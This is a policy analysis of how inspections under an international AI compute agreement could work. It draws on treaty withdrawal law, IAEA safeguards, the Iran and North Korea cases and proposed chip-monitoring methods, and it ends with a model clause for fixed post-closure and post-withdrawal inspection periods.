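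But Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so negotiators can add a survival clause that keeps inspections going for, say, five years after a state leaves. The state consents to those inspections when it ratifies the treaty. If it turned inspectors away during that period, it would breach a duty that still bound it.

Article 70 also preserves any right "created through the execution of the treaty" before the treaty ended. This is a weak basis for continuing inspections, because the article releases states from further performance of the treaty, which would include admitting inspectors after withdrawal. Negotiators who want inspections to continue should say so in the treaty.

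The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. However, lawyers widely regard most of the convention's rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the convention.

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes several kinds of treaty that already depart from the default by keeping some obligations in force after withdrawal or termination. A state that leaves the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a member. Many investment treaties between two countries protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. These periods are a weaker precedent for inspections than their length suggests, because a foreign investor can take a claim to arbitrators abroad, whereas inspectors need someone in the host country to let them in.

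The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims instead postpone the exit of a state that is at war. A withdrawal normally takes effect a year after notice, but a state at war remains bound until peace has come and it has finished releasing and returning the people the conventions protect. An AI agreement could similarly postpone a state's exit until inspectors had finished an agreed list of tasks.

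Even without such a rule, a notice period gives inspectors some time. According to Helfer, treaties most often require six or twelve months' notice, and all of a state's duties continue until the notice period ends. A state that ignores the conditions for leaving legally remains a party and may be in breach.

### Nuclear safeguards that follow the material

The closest precedents for inspections that continue after an agreement ends come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Its safeguards are inspections and accounting checks to confirm that a country is not using nuclear material for weapons. The older kind of safeguards agreement covers only listed items, usually a reactor or fuel that another country has supplied.

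The IAEA's 1968 rules for these item-specific agreements let safeguards lapse when an agreement expired, although they described it as "desirable" for safeguards to continue on material that a country produced with supplied items (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). A country could therefore have bought a reactor, waited for the agreement to expire and then used the reactor without inspections.

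According to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), the agency's governing board decided in 1973 that the length of new safeguards agreements should depend on how long a country actually used the items they covered. It also decided that the duties attached to nuclear material should outlast the agreement, until the IAEA ended safeguards on that material.

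North Korea signed an agreement of this type for a research reactor from the Soviet Union. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1977) covers the reactor, its Soviet fuel and any nuclear material that North Korea makes with either of them, including later generations of material. It has no withdrawal clause or end date, and it remains in force until the IAEA has ended safeguards on everything it covers. Safeguards on the reactor can end only after the IAEA finds that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Safeguards on material can end if, for example, North Korea has used it up or returned it to the supplier. The agreement takes these conditions from the 1968 rules but omits the one about expiry.

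The newer kind of safeguards agreement is much broader but easier to escape. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These comprehensive agreements last only as long as the country stays in the NPT. Article 26 of North Korea's agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), contains this rule.

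The 1992 agreement also suspended safeguards under the 1977 agreement, but only while the 1992 agreement was in force. A notice in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1992) dates the suspension from 10 April 1992. On a plain reading, safeguards on the Soviet reactor should have resumed when North Korea left the NPT. They would have been of limited use because they did not cover the nuclear plants North Korea had built itself.

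Albania accepted terms closer to what an AI agreement would need. Its 1988 agreement covered all nuclear facilities and material in the country for a fixed term, and provided for safeguards to continue on all of them after the agreement ended. As of 1989, no other country had asked for this type of agreement.

None of these precedents bound a great power. The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA inspect only civil facilities they had chosen, and they could generally withdraw material from safeguards for military use. An AI agreement would need the United States and China, and neither has accepted nuclear inspections that it could not end.

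Item-specific safeguards also depended on the supplier's bargaining power, since a country that wanted a foreign reactor had to accept the conditions. Governments that export AI chips could ask for similar terms, under which inspections would follow the chips until they wore out or became obsolete. This would work best with countries that could not make or buy good chips elsewhere.

### The Iran deal's access periods

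The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had longer inspection periods than either missile treaty. Iran concluded it with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, and it took effect on 16 January 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). On top of Iran's NPT safeguards, the deal gave the IAEA extra access for periods that started on that day:

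- For 15 years, inspectors could have daily access to the uranium enrichment buildings at Natanz.
- For 20 years, they could monitor Iran's production of key centrifuge parts. Centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium.
- For 25 years, they could track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

The longest monitoring periods applied to the earliest steps in the process. A secret Iranian enrichment plant would need centrifuges and uranium, so monitoring the supply of both could help reveal it. An AI agreement could likewise monitor the supply of chips for longer than it monitored old data centres.

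In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, about five years into periods of 15 to 25 years. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran had stated in the deal itself that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. Evans's *Going, Going, Gone?* notes that Iranian officials also raised the possibility of leaving the NPT.

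The state that withdrew was not the one being inspected. Anyone drafting a clause to preserve inspection rights after withdrawal would therefore have to decide whether a state must keep admitting inspectors once its partners have left and it has lost the benefits of the treaty. Few governments would accept that obligation.

Iran's ordinary safeguards duties did continue, because they came from its separate 1974 agreement with the IAEA.

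| Agreement | Event | What survives | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and START I | A party withdraws | No inspections | None |
| Investment treaties with a survival clause | The treaty ends | Protection of existing investments | 10, 15 or 20 years |
| Item-specific safeguards under the 1973 decision | The agreement ends | Safeguards on supplied nuclear material and material made with supplied items | Until the IAEA ends them |
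| Albania's 1988 agreement | The agreement ends | Safeguards on all nuclear material and facilities | No stated limit |
| Comprehensive NPT safeguards | The state leaves the NPT | No inspections under that agreement | None |
| 2015 Iran deal | Iran stops carrying it out | Only Iran's separate NPT safeguards | While Iran stays in the NPT |

### How inspectors lost access in North Korea and Iran

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA caught it doing undeclared work with plutonium. Ford writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea suspended its withdrawal just before it was due to take effect that June, then completed it in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment.

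North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002, while it was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards agreement was in force. It let inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in April 2009.

The NPT requires a state to give three months' notice of withdrawal to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and to state the "extraordinary events" behind its decision (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). The notice gives other governments time to respond, but does not oblige the state to admit inspectors after it leaves. Governments have done little to fix this. The IAEA's board strengthened inspections in 1997 after discovering how much Iraq had hidden, but the Carnegie Endowment (2018) found that no comparable measures followed North Korea's withdrawal.

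The IAEA now has to monitor North Korea from outside the country. In April 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, reported a rapid increase in activity at the Yongbyon reactor and more work at other plants there, according to Euronews (2026). He estimated the country's arsenal at a few dozen warheads. Remote monitoring can evidently detect a large programme at a known site, but it has not stopped North Korea's programme.

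Iran has not left the NPT, and its safeguards agreement is still in force, but it has kept the IAEA out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Grossi told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran that month, according to Grossi's June statement (IAEA, 2026).

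Some inspections have resumed since then, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. On 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back into the key sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

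Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then the inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites for 17 months.

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military attack and will fully resume its safeguards duties when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor.

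Both countries refused access they were legally required to give, as Russia did under New START in 2022. A survival clause would not have helped much in any of these cases, because the inspectors already had the right to enter.

### Two proposals for leaving an AI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It was drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Members would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A state could leave only after giving twelve months' notice and removing its covered chips.

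Under this approach, verification happens before the withdrawal takes effect. The state is still a party during the notice period, so inspectors have their usual rights and do not need a survival clause. It is also easier to check that chips have left a building than to monitor for years how a former member uses them. However, this approach would not deal with AI models that the state had already trained.

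Twelve months should be long enough to remove chips from sites that inspectors already know. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives states 120 days to find all their large groups of chips and move them to declared facilities. Removal from known sites should not take much longer.

The harder problem is that a government would have to give up its chips just when it felt it needed them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. A country outside the agreement then obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Finke argues that members should be able to leave the agreement in time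 to stay ahead of that country.

The notice period therefore depends on how fast the outsider can build. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI: the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a leading AI data centre took about four. On this basis Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

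Finke's figure assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and that construction times stay the same. If members could track chips well enough to get earlier warning, they could accept a longer notice period. Faster construction would be a reason for a shorter one.

A four-month notice period looks much less safe if the state that leaves is itself the danger. Its data centres would already be running, so it could start a banned training run on the day its notice expired, and the other members would have had only four months' warning. MIRI's terms would protect them better if followed, but a government that is leaving because it fears a rival is unlikely to hand over its chips first. Finke also warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom to act. Strict exit terms might therefore lead a state to leave without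 following them, or not to join.

### Would a state that leaves still admit inspectors?

The main objection to post-withdrawal inspections is that a government willing to leave an agreement will also be willing to turn inspectors away. Under a survival clause, the government legally consents to the inspections years in advance, but inspectors still need its permission to enter a site. The objection also applies to MIRI's terms, since a state could refuse inspectors during its notice period, as North Korea did before it left the NPT.

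The objection is strong but does not cover every case. A government that left because of a rival outside the agreement might let inspectors stay to reassure its former partners, so that they did not start racing as well. Even North Korea has accepted that it could not leave a treaty. In 1997 it tried to withdraw from the UN's main covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant, according to Helfer. But submitting a report was a much smaller concession than opening a weapons site would be.

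Supporters of post-withdrawal inspections can answer that a refusal is useful evidence. If a state must allow inspections and blocks them, the other members have a reason to suspect it and can respond without its cooperation. A resolution text from the IAEA (2026) treats Iran's refusal this way, citing Grossi's finding that the long loss of access to Iran's enriched uranium is a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance.

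A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt the more often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose the other members think there is a 50 per cent chance that a departing state is hiding banned work, and expect a guilty state to refuse inspectors nine times out of ten. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to 75 per cent if an innocent state would refuse three times out of ten, but only to 60 per cent if an innocent state would refuse six times out of ten.

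A state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspections for fear that the findings could help an attacker. Iran has an obvious reason for this fear, whatever else it may be hiding, because its nuclear sites were bombed in two wars. A state that left an AI agreement might likewise worry that inspectors were choosing targets, because Scher and colleagues' plan includes disrupting dangerous AI projects if necessary.

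Members could also hold back benefits until the inspections were finished. The Iran deal worked like this at the start, when the UN lifted its sanctions only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had made the first cuts to its programme. Members of an AI agreement could do the same with chip sales or access to computing power. They could withhold these without the leaving state's help, but the inspections would go ahead only if that state wanted the benefits enough, and a country that made its own advanced chips might not.

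The benefits must also remain available to a state that has left. The draft on the book's website would deny non-members any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if used without supervision. A departing state would lose its supply whether or not it admitted inspectors, so it would have little reason to let them in. Members would have to keep offering some benefit to departing states that admitted inspectors, such as continued sales of chips for supervised use.

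A third answer is to put the inspections in a separate protocol with its own exit rule, so that a state could leave the main agreement and still have to accept inspections. Some Latin American countries' safeguards agreements work similarly. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, these agreements last as long as the country belongs to either the NPT or the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region, so leaving only one of the treaties does not end the inspections.

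The protocol should state its exit rule explicitly. If it said nothing, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would generally prevent a state from withdrawing, though lawyers still dispute the exceptions. A clear rule that inspections continue after withdrawal would at least make refusing them a breach rather than a lawful choice, and therefore stronger evidence. Inspectors would still need the former member's cooperation for every visit. If it refused, the other members would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and what they had learned before it left.

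## Which data centres inspectors would visit and what they could check

While every party still allowed inspections, inspectors would start from a list of sites. At a listed data centre, they could already count chips, read serial numbers and apply seals. They could not yet reliably tell what the chips were computing, which is often more important to know.

### The sites on the list

Most sites on the list would be covered data centres in use. A data centre is covered if its AI computing capacity exceeds the agreement's threshold, and its owner must then declare it. Inspectors would check that the chips matched the declaration and were being used within the rules.

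The list should also include formerly declared data centres whose owners have removed the chips or switched the building to other computing. An emptied data centre still has its power supply and cooling, so its owner could refill it much faster than build a new one. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspections of facilities that hold covered groups of chips. An agreement modelled on it would need to add a provision like the INF Treaty's paragraph 5(b), which allowed inspections of missile bases to continue after the bases had closed.

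Chip stores would hold spares, broken chips and chips from closed sites. These stores are hard to monitor from a distance because a chip in a box uses no power and gives off no heat. Under the same draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could not hide good chips by declaring them scrap. Owners would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips.

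Chip factories would come under a separate arrangement, as missile plants did. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed at a declared site. The draft would end this monitoring once a factory had closed or changed its business under supervision. START I was stricter, since inspectors could normally still make occasional visits to a missile plant after production stopped. An AI agreement should follow START I here, because a factory that quietly restarted could supply many secret sites.

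### How the threshold changes the list

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of total memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations, the size at which monitoring would begin, and two years for one of 10²⁴, the size the draft would ban.

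Nobody has a full count of clusters that small. The best public count, by Epoch AI, covers large sites. It lists 99 AI data centres, whose computers can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the list covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent.

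In September 2026, an earlier version of the list had 86 sites with about 13.9 million H100-equivalents, according to data republished by Globaia (2026), a visualisation group. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of the world total at 44 per cent that month, which implies a total of roughly 32 million. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had estimated the total at more than 15 million.

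If only one per cent of those 32 million were in clusters just above the 16-chip threshold, there would be almost 20,000 such clusters. By comparison, the IAEA covers just over 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

Scher and colleagues propose making owners move small clusters into fewer, larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chips at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay there. Inspectors would then have far fewer places to visit, but governments would first have to find all the small clusters. The table gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard that would be. The power figures are calculated from two sites in the Globaia data, one with mostly H100s and the other with Nvidia's newer, more efficient B300s.

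| H100-equivalents | Power the computers need | How easily other governments could find an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 to 24 kilowatts | Possibly very hard, as for anything below 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 to 1.5 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 9 to 15 megawatts | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 100,000 | 87 to 151 megawatts | Hard to hide |

The estimate for 10,000 looks optimistic for anyone without secret intelligence. Epoch AI warns that its search can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt site using B300s could hold about 115,000 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, the same computing capacity fits into a smaller, less conspicuous building.

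A threshold of around 10,000 chips would still be the more practical starting point, because inspectors could begin with a few hundred or a few thousand sites. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which owners declare sites above 100,000 chips within ten days and sites above 10,000 within the next 30, but warn that a delay gives states more time to hide chips. A high threshold also gives owners a reason to split their chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might carry out one large training run together.

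Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years about 41 H100-equivalents could train a model that had required 10,000 at the start. The INF negotiators did not have this problem, because a range of 500 kilometres meant the same in 2001 as in 1988. An AI agreement would have to lower its threshold over time or slow the research that reduces the computing needed for training, as the draft proposes.

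### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a government has declared a data centre with 50,000 H100s in 6,250 servers. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, the other side would already have a register of the chips' location, type, serial numbers and connections. The owner's government would update this register at least every 90 days.

Before travelling, the inspectors would compare the declaration with satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images to count the cooling units outside a building and estimate how much heat they can remove. It then uses that figure to estimate how much power the computers use and the probable number of chips. At a Google data centre in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

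Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the images suggested 50,000 chips, the real number could easily be 36,000 or 70,000. Computing capacity per megawatt also depends on the type of chip. In the Globaia data, CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, uses 28 megawatts to run B300s equivalent to about 32,000 H100s. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China needs 169 megawatts for about the same capacity, because it is thought to use H20s, a much weaker Nvidia chip.

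Once inside, inspectors could narrow the range by reading the electricity meters, which requires no new technology. The readings could expose a declaration that was far too low, but not a few thousand extra chips. They would show how many chips the building could support rather than how many it contained.

**Racks and chips.** The inspectors would then count the servers and open some of them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Counting 6,250 servers is fairly easy, but opening them all would disrupt the site. If five per cent of the servers contained something other than the declared chips, a team that opened 100 at random would almost certainly find at least one of them. If only one per cent did, the chance would fall to about 64 per cent. One per cent of the site's chips is 500, more than 30 times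 the draft's threshold, so random checks are much better at enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, as START I teams did with mobile missiles, because a count alone cannot show whether the owner has borrowed chips from another site for the day. They would also look for signs of tampering, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists among the tasks of a data centre inspection.

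Inspectors could learn more from serial numbers on chips than they did from those on missiles, because chip manufacturers and dealers have sales records. A number that appears in those records but on no government's register suggests that a chip is missing. Inspectors could start using printed numbers now, but an owner might copy them. A secret digital key inside each chip would be harder to copy, though Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even a perfect register would not help inspectors find chips that had never entered the records.

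Inspectors could seal spare servers and empty halls, then check at the next visit whether anyone had opened them. Seals are a mature technology. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA count of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. But a broken seal shows only that someone has interfered, and the owner may have a good excuse.

Inspectors would also trace the cables between servers, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a site could have fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow links between the groups. The chips could still run finished models for users, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

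This limit would probably need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check it without seeing any of the owner's code. It is the most promising of the near-term methods. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, and the owner could replace the cables after the inspectors left unless seals or cameras protected them.

The last step, checking what the chips are running, is the least developed. Most of the methods in the table come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Belfield describes the random challenges.

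| Method | Evidence it would give | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A log of each chip's activity | Basic versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them | Owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | A record to compare with the declared work | Needs research and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
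| Power sensors, with some jobs run again elsewhere | Whether the declared jobs are real and account for the site's total use | Needs research and testing | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the jobs |
| Coded challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is free to answer or busy with something else | A proposal | The auditor learns nothing about the job itself |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Testimony from staff | Usable now | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

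Baker and colleagues concluded that a state could probably get around the chip-based methods and the separate monitoring devices until researchers made substantial progress. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such controls. A government that wanted inspections to start in 2026 would have to rely mainly on counting, cable limits, cameras and people.

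Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test for SS-20s. No physical measurement would convince experts on both sides of what an AI system can do.

The last step would have to be very precise, judging by the draft's own numbers. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes one H100 about 280,000 hours, so the 50,000 chips in this example could in principle finish it in under six hours. That run would use only about 0.3 per cent of the site's available chip time over the 90 days between updates of the register, so the owner would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of that time to rule it out. If the agreement banned only runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the same site would need about 23 days to complete a banned run. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work on roughly that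 scale, with thousands of chips running for months.

### Resident monitors and remote sensors

Resident monitors are worth having where many chips pass through a few places, so chip factories are the best site for them. Scher and colleagues say that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably only two or three plants can support. Monitors there could record every new chip before it entered the market, much as the Americans at Votkinsk recorded new missiles. China's chip industry is growing, so its plants would need monitors too.

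Large chip stores would also suit resident monitoring while owners were emptying data centres and shipments arrived every week. A gate check would be less useful at an ordinary data centre, where the main concern is how the owner uses the chips inside. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors, cameras and sensors to check the chips themselves continuously. If those checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

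Occasional visits make more sense at an emptied data centre, where nothing should be moving. Remote sensors could replace most of those visits. If technicians had disconnected the main power supply and sealed the switchgear, a camera and a power meter could show other governments that the power remained off. Satellites could provide a second check. In December 2025, images of Zhangbei showed snow in the fans of some cooling units. Warm air from running units would have melted the snow, so its presence suggested that those units were idle.

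Sensors could also replace visits to a sealed chip store once all the chips were inside. The agreement would need to give inspectors an immediate right to visit if a sensor failed or a seal was broken. Otherwise, the host could escape monitoring by blaming faulty equipment.

Remote sensors cannot yet replace on-site inspectors at working data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay in each answer showing roughly how far the chip was from the server. Scher and colleagues think that chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

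### Where the missile comparison breaks down

Unlike the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, AI chips have lawful uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. START I is a closer comparison, but its inspectors could check most of its limits by counting. Inspectors at declared sites could check a cap on the number of chips in the same way, but they would struggle to check a ban on certain uses.

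Timing is a more serious problem. A missile base commander had large vehicles to move, but a data centre operator could stop a banned training run within minutes and start a permitted job long before inspectors arrived. No number of visits can solve this. Continuous monitoring could. Physical limits such as slow cables could also work, because an operator cannot rewire thousands of servers in minutes.

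A customer in one country can rent chips in another, and Epoch AI often cannot find out who is using a site or how much of it they use. But a limit on training can apply to the chips wherever the customer is, so inspectors may not need to identify remote users. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people in non-member countries rent chips in member states because those chips would remain under monitoring. If an agreement banned particular users, inspectors would need customer records as well.

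New sites are the greatest difficulty. The INF Treaty could work from a nearly fixed list of old bases because neither side could lawfully open another, but data centre owners keep opening new sites. Arnold (2026) reports in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that construction was under way at 831 data centre sites of all kinds in 2025. Very large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), though the fastest leading site took about four months. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A list that closed when the agreement began would soon leave out most of the world's AI computing.

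An agreement can cover lawful new sites by keeping the list open and inspecting each addition, as START I did. Secret sites are much harder, as the United States learned from Russia's 9M729 missile. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than looking for hidden buildings, because few companies can make the chips and a secret site is useless without them. This would work better for future chips than for the millions already sold. Governments would have to trace those through sales records, and some chips would probably remain missing.

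Satellite searches could help, but public ones are weakest in China, where the United States would most want them. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out* are in China, which the group attributes to the limits of open sources. Chinese officials could find American sites much more easily, because the owners file permits that anyone can read. The American government presumably knows of more Chinese sites than it has published, but it could not easily cite them in a dispute without revealing how it found them.

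### Espionage and managed access

Companies and armed forces would object that inspectors could steal their secrets. The risk is greater than it was at missile bases, where inspectors could not carry off an SS-25, because a trained AI model is a set of files and anyone who copied them would have the whole product. Inspectors might also see customers' data or military work, and spies could use the monitoring devices to gain access to a data centre's systems.

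The usual reply is managed access, rules that let inspectors determine whether the host is complying while the host shields unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during certain inspections. At a data centre, covering screens would be reasonable, but logging off every computer would defeat the purpose of the visit.

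Managed access works well for the simpler checks, because inspectors can count chips, read labels and trace cables without seeing a model or any customer's data. Chips are too small for the INF Treaty's size rule, but a rule based on power could serve a similar purpose. With B300s, a cluster at the 16-chip threshold needs about 14 kilowatts. The host could keep inspectors out of any room whose power supply could not provide that much, since the room could not run such a cluster. The room might still contain chips that were switched off, so the host should have to show that any sealed crates or cabinets held something else.

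This kind of rule would be useful at commercial sites, where many firms may share a building. In Atlanta, for example, SpaceXAI has about 12,400 chips in part of a building it shares with other tenants, according to Globaia. Inspectors would have little reason to enter another tenant's rooms if the power supply there was too small for a large group of AI chips.

Checking what the chips are running without revealing secrets is much harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the monitoring devices, and that secure computers analyse the data without releasing it. In the best case, inspectors would learn only whether the work matched the declaration. Those systems still need research, so managed access is weakest where disclosure would harm companies most.

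Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would have to protect sensitive information and pass on only what was relevant to the agreement, but the agreement's technical body would give the United States and China everything it received. This is another weakness, because a French company or the Indian government could reasonably fear that both countries would see whatever the inspectors recorded. The safest protection would be to limit what the instruments recorded.

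Military data centres would need special terms. The draft allows more automated checks there and less access for foreign inspectors, but acknowledges that other members might see this as unfair. It could also be dangerous, because a government planning to cheat would naturally choose the sites with the lightest inspections. Sites with less access should therefore have tighter physical limits, such as slow cables between groups of chips, which inspectors can check without learning what the chips do. Armed forces might reject those limits too. If they did, the other members would have to accept a gap in the inspections or insist that the military keep its chips below the threshold.

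### Who would inspect

Fears of spying depend partly on who the inspectors work for. In their study for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at how 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 had settled this question, examining 99 compliance mechanisms.

Parties to two-country treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-country treaties. According to the study, this is because two governments can organise visits to each other more easily than a hundred can. A government also finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as politically motivated.

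Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers conclude that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing and use visits to investigate anything unusual. The monitoring network they propose would use electricity data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteer.

The figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which methods worked best. The link between institutions and remote monitoring may also reflect what those institutions monitor. The IAEA needs cameras because nuclear material stays in use for years, and the body that watches for nuclear tests needs sensors worldwide. Still, AI computing resembles both cases because it runs continuously, so the recommendation is sensible.

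An agreement led by the United States and China would not fit neatly into either group. Scher and colleagues would combine the two approaches, with a common technical body alongside separate American and Chinese verification efforts. Their draft also bars members from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding things from those satellites. In the Uppsala data, all ten rules against interference and all seven bans on concealment were in two-party treaties, so including them in a worldwide agreement would be new.

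Neither approach deals with undeclared sites unless inspectors can visit them. The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which INF inspectors could not do before they reached a base. But every member of the council that runs the treaty would have to agree to each inspection. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

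Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger such inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to request them when the suspected state had a powerful ally. Governments could then no longer block an inspection by not requesting it, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counted as unusual, and a secret site might produce no data that could trigger an inspection.

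## The terms of a fixed inspection period in an AI agreement

A fixed inspection period could begin when an owner empties a data centre while the agreement remains in force, as happened at the missile bases, or when a state leaves the agreement. The clause below illustrates both cases, with a closure version for emptied sites and a withdrawal version for departing states. It is not a proposal, and its five-year length is an assumption.

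### The model clause

| Term | Treaty source | Closure version | Withdrawal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | INF Article X(8) | Five years for each site, from the day it counts as empty | Five years for every site, from the day of exit |
| Declaration and first visit | INF Articles IX(5) and XI(4); START I baseline inspections | 30 days' notice of closure, then one visit within 60 days | Full declaration with the notice of withdrawal, then a visit to every site before exit |
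| Site list | INF Article XI(5)(b); START I new facility inspections | Emptied sites | Emptied, working and new sites |
| Yearly quota | INF Article XI(5) | Half the sites on the list | Half the sites on the list |
| Notice | START I Inspection Protocol, Sections III and VI | 16 hours before landing; site named 4 to 24 hours after landing; nine hours to get there | The same, with five-year visas issued before exit |
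| Access | START I Inspection Protocol, Section XIII | Every room with enough power to exceed the agreement's threshold | The same rooms, but only to count chips and read serial numbers |
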